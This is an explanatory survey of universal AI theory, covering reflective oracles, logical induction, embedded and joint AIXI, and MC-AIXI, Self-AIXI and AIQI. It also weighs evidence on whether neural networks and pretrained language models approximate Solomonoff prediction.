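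Small sets of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect in every round. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does. One such set contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", plus the version that never defects first. A player facing one of these strategies only has to decide when, if ever, to defect, so the best response is also in the set. If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response can fall outside the set. Adding the missing response changes the other player's beliefs, and that player's new best response may also be missing.

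*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids this problem with a set of hypotheses that contains every environment a program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. If a program might never answer, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible answers. The weighted average of all these environments is also in the set. So is an optimal policy for each of them, because an agent with two actions only has to ask the oracle which is worth more, and can take either if they are worth the same. The set also includes all computable policies. An agent that plans like AIXI but uses this set, sometimes called reflective AIXI, can therefore consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself.

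Nobody can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that one of them is limit-computable. They list all possible questions and build up the answers in stages:

1. At stage k, choose provisional answers to the first k questions.
2. Run the machines in those questions for k steps, and check that the answers do not break the oracle's rules.
3. If they pass, add another question and make all the answers more precise.
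4. If no extension passes, go back and change an earlier answer.

Each stage of the search has finitely many choices, so the search returns to that stage only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles. Reflective AIXI is therefore limit-computable, unlike the original AIXI with an infinite lifetime. The oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem, because its random answers hide the necessary information.

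A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two agents in repeated matching pennies whose dogmatic priors keep each of them to a set policy. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the second always plays heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its play, but their priors deter them from trying. Thompson sampling overcomes this because it explores at random. For any margin, however small, the probability that each agent's policy is within that margin of a best response approaches 1. The agents may still be unprepared for situations that never come up in play.

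Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) correct the 2016 result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They report that the earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and did not correctly state or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, in which the players know the game. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The new paper gives a proof for known repeated games and allows more than two actions. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that the players end up close to random equilibria, such as playing each side half the time in matching pennies, since a player who maximises expected reward never has to randomise.

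### A reasoner unsure of its own calculations

A reflective oracle does the hard calculations for the agent. A machine inside the world has to do its own, and it is uncertain of each result until it finishes the calculation. Standard probability theory does not cover this kind of uncertainty, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof. It therefore does not allow a one in ten chance that some distant digit of π is 7.

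*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements through an imaginary market. A contract on a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the reasoner's current probability for that statement. Each day a slow, reliable process proves a few more statements. The traders are all the computer programs that can decide quickly what to buy and sell. The prices meet the paper's standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

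This standard guarantees that if a quick program can list true statements that take a very long time to prove, their prices approach $1, usually long before the proofs arrive. If the prices stayed low, a trader could keep making money by buying them. If no quick program can find a pattern in the digits of π that the reasoner considers, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. The reasoner also learns about its own prices. The price of a sentence that amounts to "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" approaches 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle settles on an even split.

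Logical induction is computable because each day's work is finite. It simulates a growing list of traders with limited budgets, then searches for prices at which their combined trades cannot earn more than a tiny amount. That search takes far too long for practical use, and the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Logical induction also only assigns probabilities, so a designer would still need a rule for choosing actions, and an agent that is uncertain about its own calculations is also uncertain about what it will do.

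### Treating actions as something to predict

The most direct way to treat AIXI as part of the world it reasons about is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to everything that happens, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses explain actions and observations by the same rules, and it chooses the action after which it predicts the highest reward.

Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but few had analysed it. Joint AIXI's choices are again too hard for any of its hypotheses to compute, so the usual guarantees do not cover a history that includes them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore studied the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their simplest environment, the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. A person would notice this pattern within a few rounds, but for some uncomputable sequences of actions,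 the predictor never becomes permanently confident of it.

The confidence the predictor loses is probability that it assigns to neither reward. If it gives 0.6 to the right reward and 0.001 to the wrong one, Solomonoff's rescaling raises the right reward's probability to 0.6/0.601, or 99.8 per cent. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this rescaling the predictor eventually learns any computable environment that involves no chance, whatever the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments with chance. The failure has been proven only for actions chosen by an adversary, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences itself.

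### Universes in place of environments

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter and a group mostly at Google published in November 2025, develops the same idea with a set of hypotheses that does contain the agent. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its observations and rewards. The set includes all computable universes, and simpler ones get more weight.

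An ordinary Bayesian agent revises its beliefs only when it observes something. An embedded one also revises them after each of its own actions, because the action is evidence about which universe it is in. This matters most when the universe contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once and believes that the other player, which runs nearly the same program, will make the same choice with a probability of 0.9. Let mutual cooperation pay each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. The agent expects

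- 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 if it cooperates, and
- 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 if it defects,

so it cooperates. It would do so whenever it thought the chance of matching choices was more than two thirds.

Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, which follows evidential decision theory. That theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. The agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's, and defecting yields 1 more whatever the other player does, so a causal reasoner defects. The Google group chose the evidential rule because it allows new ways to reach cooperation and because it fits current AI models, which estimate what usually follows an action. Neither reason would persuade someone who thinks the agent is mistaking a sign of cooperation for a cause of it.

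The paper proves that if an agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, agent included, then its predictions of both itself and the world converge to the true probabilities. It uses this result to show that the play of a group of such agents approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Under further conditions, the agents reach an equilibrium that reflects their true similarities and, unlike a Nash equilibrium, can include cooperation between twins in the prisoner's dilemma.

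These results depend on a grain of truth, which is harder to guarantee here than for an ordinary agent. The true universe includes the agent, so changing the agent's prior changes its behaviour and therefore the universe. The group gives two solutions, an extension of reflective oracles and a new construction called the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses can contain agents that use the same predictor. The paper proves that this inductor exists and that the simplicity prior always leads the agent to expect some similarity between itself and the rest of its universe. A universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000.

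The agent must also give every possible action some probability, since it cannot work out what would follow an action it is certain it will never take. The paper calls this a grain of uncertainty. A very small grain satisfies the definition but may not be much use. Suppose an agent has an unlucky prior and is almost sure that it always pulls the left lever. It gives a weight of one in a million to the only universe in which it pulls the right lever, and in that universe a disaster follows. When the agent asks what would happen if it pulled right, it must set aside every other universe, so it expects the disaster and pulls left, which confirms its belief about itself. The convergence theorem still holds, because it covers only the actions the agent takes.

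The framework also doesn't fully deal with the anvil. The paper's ideal agent predicts its own actions but ignores those predictions when it plans. Like AIXI, it assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, so it could accept the 5 and let the anvil fall. A simpler version in the paper plans only one step ahead and uses its model of itself to predict the rest. If that model correctly predicted the damage, the agent would expect 5 from accepting and 10 from refusing, so it would refuse. But the theorems about both versions assume the agent keeps following its rule forever, and an agent damaged by an anvil no longer does.

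### Agents that the universe computes

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In their most extreme model, the universe is a single large computation and the agent is a string of bits on its tape. The agent's calculations are part of that computation, which sets their speed and can overwrite any of the agent's bits. An anvil falling on the agent is then an ordinary event that changes some of those bits.

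The agent can't do the maximising here, because its own calculations are part of what happens. Orseau and Ring instead have a designer choose the agent's program. The best program up to a certain length is the one with the highest expected value once installed, given what the designer believes about the universe. This resembles Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, but it also accounts for ways the world might alter the program.

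The definition covers every difficulty in this section but helps little with any of them. It doesn't specify what a good program would look like, or how such a program would reason about an anvil that could destroy it or about agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter think the definition captures all the problems of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

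### Repair or replacement

Reflective oracles come closest to solving this problem. An agent that uses one still plans to maximize expected reward under a simplicity prior, but it can also consider hypotheses in which the world contains agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach, reflective AIXI, excellent and perhaps underappreciated. They see its unlimited computing power as its most serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

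This repair makes it harder to treat AIXI as a single upper limit on intelligence. The reward available to an agent interacting with equally capable agents depends on what the others do, which depends on which equilibrium the shared oracle selects. Any ranking of such agents therefore depends on the choice of oracle as well as the choice of universal Turing machine.

The 2025 framework goes further and replaces the ideal, because its agents act differently. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two embedded agents cooperate and earn 3 each, while two ordinary Bayesian agents defect and earn 1 each. Against a player who always cooperates, the ordinary agent earns 4, and an embedded agent that mistakes that player for its twin earns 3. Which is the better benchmark depends on how often an agent meets others like itself and whether one accepts evidential reasoning at all.

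Genewein and colleagues, who include Wyeth and Hutter, still describe the original AIXI in 2026 as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. This description is defensible for tasks in which nothing threatens the machine and no equal is present, such as predicting a sequence or opening a combination lock. It is harder to defend for one of the routes to superintelligence that their report discusses, in which large numbers of AI systems work together, because each system would operate among many agents about as capable as itself.

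## Whether real learning systems approximate the ideal

Despite the gaps in the theory, researchers have tried for years to scale AIXI down into a program that can run. Pennachin and Goertzel describe two steps, first proving that an impractical algorithm is fully general and then finding a practical approximation to it. More recently, engineers built large neural networks first, and theorists then argued that these networks approximate the ideal. Wang rejects the premise of both approaches, that practical intelligence is the ideal with less computing power.

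### Monte Carlo AIXI

AIXI has to average over every program and search every possible future. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three co-authors published MC-AIXI, an agent that approximates both steps with less computation. Suwandi (2026) describes the agent in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* as a mixture of context trees combined with Monte Carlo planning.

A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and the number of bits it uses depends on their values. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that bit is 1, but the last two if it is 0. There are about 210 billion different trees that use at most six bits, so running each one separately would take far too long. Because the trees share branches, a method called context tree weighting can average over all of them while updating only the seven nodes that match the latest bits. The average gives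 more weight to smaller trees. Within this class of hypotheses, the agent gets the full Bayesian average without the factor of 2^l that makes AIXItl impossible to build.

The approximation is less general than the ideal. For example, a short program can print a sequence with a 1 at every position that is a square number (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and a 0 everywhere else, so Solomonoff's predictor would learn it after a limited amount of error. But from position 16 onwards, every 1 follows at least six 0s, and so do more and more of the 0s. A tree that looks back six bits can't distinguish such a 1 from such a 0, so it keeps missing the 1s forever.

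MC-AIXI plans by sampling possible futures, taking more samples for actions that look promising. It might examine a few thousand futures where AIXI would consider a trillion, so it can miss a good plan that AIXI would find.

Veness and his co-authors tested the agent on small problems, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. The agent started without knowing the rules and could learn several different games using one general formula, but the formula covered only context trees rather than all programs. In a DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues call such approximations an active area of research and say that practical algorithms that scale up remain elusive.

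### Networks trained on random programs

Veness and Hutter also worked on a later attempt with Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), they trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. Most of the computation happens once, during training, so each later prediction needs little. Researchers call this "amortising" the computation.

A small example shows why it can work. Suppose half of the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. The network sees only the flips. Its penalty for each one, called the log loss, is 1 bit if it gave the actual result a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 3 bits for 1/8, and so on. Among sequences that begin with three heads, 17 out of 18 continue with a fourth, so the network gets the lowest average penalty by giving heads a probability of 17/18. A Bayesian reasoner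 arrives at the same figure. Three heads raise the weight of the always-heads coin from 1/2 to 8/9, and

8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

The network has never received a list of the coins or a rule for revising weights, but to reach the lowest possible loss, it must make the same predictions as a system that has both.

Grau-Moya and colleagues replaced the coins with programs. They ran random programs on a universal machine, as in the thought experiment behind Solomonoff's prior, and used the output as training data. Because some programs run or print forever, the team cut each one off after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols and limited it to 200 cells of memory.

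Most random programs produce dull output. The team made some combinations of instructions more likely than others, which increased the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They proved that such a bias preserves universality under mild conditions, including that every finite string keeps a nonzero probability. Biasing the programs has the same effect as choosing another universal machine, which makes AIXI's ranking subjective but here lets a designer favour useful patterns.

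The team trained five kinds of network in three sizes each. The kinds included transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that processes one symbol at a time and updates a memory. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, counting repeats.

| Source of the sequences | What the team compared the networks with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random context trees | Context tree weighting, the best possible predictor for this source | The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
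| 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The correct answers | Larger networks did better, and the largest transformer did best |
| Random programs | An upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor | Every network did better than the limit |

The context trees provide the clearest evidence, because the ideal predictions are known exactly. The result for random programs is weaker evidence, because a network can have a loss below the upper bound for Solomonoff's predictor and still be far from the ideal. If a program has a probability of 2^(−60), the predictor's total loss on its output is at most 60 bits, but the true loss could be much lower because other programs may print the same output.

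Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training on random programs helps with other problems. Transformers trained only on program output became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks. This suggests they had learned some general patterns, but not that they could predict any computable sequence.

On sequences four times longer than those in training, LSTMs did fairly well but transformers failed. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, notes that context tree weighting does not have this problem. A network can thus match the ideal predictor on the lengths it was trained on without having learned a method that works for all lengths.

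More training brings networks closer to the ideal in some simple cases. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes experiments in which transformers had to infer the rule behind a series of numerical examples. Their predictions generally moved closer to the Bayesian ones with more training prompts and longer prompts. For prediction, at least, this counts against Wang's view that limited systems need not become more like unlimited ones as they grow.

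### Moving planning into prediction

An agent that predicts well still has to choose actions. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces most of AIXI's search with predictions about the agent's own behaviour. For each available action, the agent estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate and uses that choice to update its predictions about its own behaviour.

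Legg and Hutter's playground slide shows how an agent can predict its own actions instead of searching two steps ahead. Suppose resting at the bottom gives a reward of 1, climbing gives 0 and sliding down gives 16. With two steps left, resting twice gives 2. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to sliding once it is at the top. Climbing is then worth 16p, which is more than 2 if p is above 1/8. Whenever the agent is at the top, it slides, because sliding gives the largest immediate reward. This raises p, which makes climbing more attractive.

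This learning can also get stuck. If p starts at 0.1, climbing is worth only 1.6, so the agent rests. It never reaches the top, so it never learns that it would slide.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's in the long run. *A Model-Free Universal AI* criticises their proof for relying on strong, ad hoc assumptions, and replaces it with one that does not need them. The new proof shows that the agent comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance.

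The same paper introduces AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total reward it will receive over a fixed number of future steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but on a small share of steps it acts at random. Its hypotheses are therefore about future reward rather than how the world works. Most practical learning agents are also "model-free" in this sense, but earlier agents with proofs of optimality in general environments all used a model.

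AIQI can learn from a prediction only after the rewards it covers have arrived, which takes ten steps if it predicts ten steps ahead. It therefore keeps several interleaved records, each with gaps long enough for the rewards to come in.

| Agent | What it predicts | How it chooses | What its designers or later authors proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Observations and rewards | Searches all possible futures | No agent has a higher average reward under its prior |
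| Self-AIXI | Observations, rewards and its own actions | Compares only the next actions | Its expected reward approaches AIXI's |
| AIQI | Future reward after each action | Takes the highest prediction, or occasionally acts at random | It eventually stays within a chosen margin of the best |

AIXI cannot have AIQI's guarantee, because AIXI never acts at random. But AIQI's random actions continue for ever. If AIQI has two levers and acts at random on 1 per cent of its steps, it pulls each lever by chance about once in 200 steps, even if it expects that lever to be fatal. Like Thompson sampling, it still counts as optimal after falling into such a trap.

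Neither agent is practical in its ideal form. The theorem about AIQI assumes a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct prediction of its own future rewards, which depend on how it behaves. A reflective oracle can supply such a set of hypotheses, but no program can compute the oracle. The two designs show that an optimal agent need not search far ahead, but they don't show how hard it would be to learn the predictions that replace the search.

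### The argument about pretraining

Language model training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a vast collection of text. Genewein and colleagues write in their DeepMind report that pretraining can be viewed as an approximation of universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. The fuller argument in the 2026 review has four premises.

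1. Prediction and compression are the same task. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability of 1/8, a standard coding method can store that symbol in about 3 bits.
2. A predictor with the lowest possible average loss on sequences from many sources makes the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of those sources.
3. The sources of human text, code and mathematics are varied enough to stand in, roughly, for the set of all programs.
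4. The network is large enough, and its training good enough, to come close to the mixture.

Mathematicians have proved the first two. The third and fourth depend on the data and on the networks.

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, who used language models to compress files. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), was trained only on text, but it compressed small image patches to 48 per cent of their original size, compared with 61.7 per cent for the image format PNG. It compressed speech recordings to 21 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. We would not expect a model that had learned only the statistics of English to compress images and speech this well.

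These percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes and the test files contained 1 gigabyte, so with the parameters included, the compressed file is about 140 times larger than the original. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) likewise found that large pretrained models compress worse than standard methods when the parameters are included.

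That objection weakens as the amount of data grows, because the parameters need to be stored only once. Chinchilla compresses text to 8.3 per cent of its original size and the common program gzip to 48.1 per cent, so Chinchilla saves about 0.4 gigabytes more than gzip for each gigabyte of text. At that rate, the savings would equal the model's own size after about 350 gigabytes of text.

Smaller networks take less space to store but are less general. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained transformers that could compete with standard methods even when their parameters were counted. According to the 2026 review, these transformers had up to 20 million parameters and did well only on the kinds of data they had seen in training. Models with a billion or more parameters also did well on unfamiliar kinds. The theory does not explain at what size between these the ability to handle unfamiliar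 data appears.

There is more direct evidence against the fourth premise. Training may never find a low-complexity solution even if one exists. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, 2026) tested a training objective that rewards short descriptions. The objective favoured a simple solution that worked well on new cases, but standard training methods failed to find it from a random start.

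Fabian Falck and colleagues tested whether language models revise their predictions as a Bayesian would. Suppose the order of some coin flips does not matter, and a model gives the next flip a 0.7 chance of heads. If it would predict 0.8 after seeing heads and 0.6 after tails, its average prediction for the second flip is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74.

A Bayesian's average would have to stay at 0.7, whatever its prior. Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this rule in leading models. Genewein and colleagues reply in their review that the theory guarantees Bayesian behaviour only at the lowest possible loss, which real models do not reach. This is a fair answer, but we can then infer little from the theory about a real model without knowing how close the model is to that minimum.

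### How a small average error can hide a large one

A predictor can have nearly the lowest possible loss on average and still fail badly in particular worlds. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, proved how badly. Suppose a certain opening occurs in one out of a million sequences from the training mixture. Take the ideal predictor and change it so that it guesses blindly for 10,000 steps after that opening. This adds at most 1 bit of loss per step, so the average total loss rises by at most

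10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 bits.

An evaluation on typical sequences would hardly detect the change. But in a world where every sequence has that opening, the predictor guesses blindly for 10,000 steps.

Li and Teng showed that the possible extra error grows in proportion to 1 divided by a world's prior weight. For Solomonoff's prior, it can double with each extra bit in the world's program, while the ideal predictor's own error limit grows by only a fixed amount per bit. The average extra error over all worlds, weighted by the prior, is still small whenever the extra loss is small. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models can do well on benchmarks overall but poorly on rare tasks. Their proof shows that such failures are possible but doesn't show that they are typical of trained networks.

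An agent can make the problem worse by choosing actions that were rare in training. Suppose someone pulled a particular lever in one out of 1,000 training runs. A large error about that lever adds very little to the average loss, but if the error makes the lever look attractive, a planner will pull it every time. Suwandi proved that the effects of rare worlds and rare actions can compound. If each is a thousand times rarer in training than in use, the same average loss can allow up to a million times as much extra error. The two factors multiply only to the extent that earlier observations reveal which world the agent is in. The loss provides no information about actions that never occurred in training.

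Both papers give designers a reason to add training data for rare tasks that matter. They also weaken the inference from AIXI to its approximations, because Solomonoff's error limit holds for every computable world, but the full limit applies to an approximate predictor only on average.

### From predicting text to acting

Chess is one way to measure how much planning a predictor can learn. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on positions from 10 million games and on evaluations of those positions by Stockfish, a strong chess program that searches ahead. The largest version solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles without searching. It could not have memorised the solutions, because none of the puzzle positions appeared in training.

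Search still helps. Leela Chess Zero, another neural chess program, had a rating of 2418 when it relied only on its network's evaluation of positions, and 2858 when it also searched. Under the usual rating formula, the searching version would win about 93 per cent of the points against the version without search. A network's predictions can therefore replace some of Stockfish's search, but not all of it at these network sizes.

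A model that learns to act from records of other people's actions can also mistake its own actions for an expert's. An expert might see which of two levers will pay and always pull that one, so that every pull in the records is followed by a payment. A model trained on these records pulls a lever at random, because each was right half the time. It then treats its own pull as evidence that an expert chose the lever, so it predicts a payment with certainty but is right only half the time. The researcher Pedro Ortega and colleagues call this a causal delusion. A remedy is for the model to treat its own actions as choices rather than evidence, and to learn from what follows them.

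Tests have shown a related gap between what models can explain and what they do. In one benchmark, leading models could explain the optimal strategy for tic-tac-toe but often failed to follow it. More examples of expert play often did not help. The 2026 review describes performance on such interactive tasks as still brittle early that year, although these results concern the models available then.

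The DeepMind report suggests adding explicit planning to a broad predictor, as AIXI does. Current agent software lets a language model plan, use tools and spend extra computation on a problem, and developers train models with rewards. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far either method supplies AIXI's decision-making part. They also say that today's models are clearly limited in learning continually, handling very long contexts and planning robustly. They conclude that their theoretical case for the current approach is neither complete nor conclusive.

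### Three meanings of "approximates AIXI"

People who say that real systems approximate AIXI may mean that AIXI describes what those systems do, that it predicts how they will behave, or that it helped engineers build them. These claims need different evidence.

The descriptive claim is well supported for small prediction problems. Networks have closely matched exact Bayesian predictors on coin flips, on coins whose bias changes without warning, and on context trees. For language models, nobody can calculate the ideal predictions, and the 2026 review describes the remaining gap as large. The claim also needs to specify how close to the ideal a system must come, since any predictor that beats guessing approximates the ideal somewhat better than guessing does.

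Researchers could refute the claim that networks approach the Bayesian ideal, at least for a particular source of data. They would choose a source for which they can calculate the Bayesian predictions, train ever larger networks on ever more data, and measure the gap between the networks' predictions and the Bayesian ones. If the gap levelled off well above zero, more scale would not be bringing those networks to the ideal. Falck's test offers a similar check on full-sized language models, since violations that remained as the models improved would count against the claim.

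The predictive claim requires the theory to rule out some results in advance, and it did so in an experiment by Genewein and an earlier group of colleagues. They trained networks on sequences of coin flips in which the coin's bias changed according to one of two patterns. A network trained on the first pattern did well on that pattern and less well on the other, as did the exact Bayesian predictor for the first pattern. The theory also led Grau-Moya and colleagues to expect that sequences from longer programs would be harder to predict, and they were.

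Success on unfamiliar data is harder to interpret. The training data may have been so broad that the new task was not really new, or the network's design may favour simple patterns that also happen to work on the new data. The 2026 review treats this as an open question. Bayesian theory gives no guarantee outside the training distribution, so it did not predict that transformers would fail on longer sequences while LSTMs handled them.

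Adding random-program data to ordinary training would test the theory more directly. Grau-Moya and colleagues propose this, and Li and Teng give a theoretical reason to expect that it would improve predictions on kinds of tasks that are rare in existing data. Researchers could train two models with the same amount of computation, replace some of one model's training text with the output of random programs, and compare the models on such tasks. The prediction would be wrong if the program output did not help at any scale, even on tasks it covered well.

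The claim that AIXI helped build today's systems has the least support. Its theory guided the design of MC-AIXI and of the networks trained on random programs, but these were small research systems. Legg's work may have encouraged DeepMind's founders to begin, but that would not mean it guided what they built. The DeepMind report, which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, says that universal AI theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine. Hutter and Legg have reason to claim more credit, so their admission is good evidence.

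The claim that the theory influenced the design of real learning systems is historical, so no benchmark can settle it. It depends on why developers chose their networks, training objectives and data. Records showing that they took a major design choice from the theory would support the claim. It would be refuted if the records showed that they made those choices for unrelated reasons.
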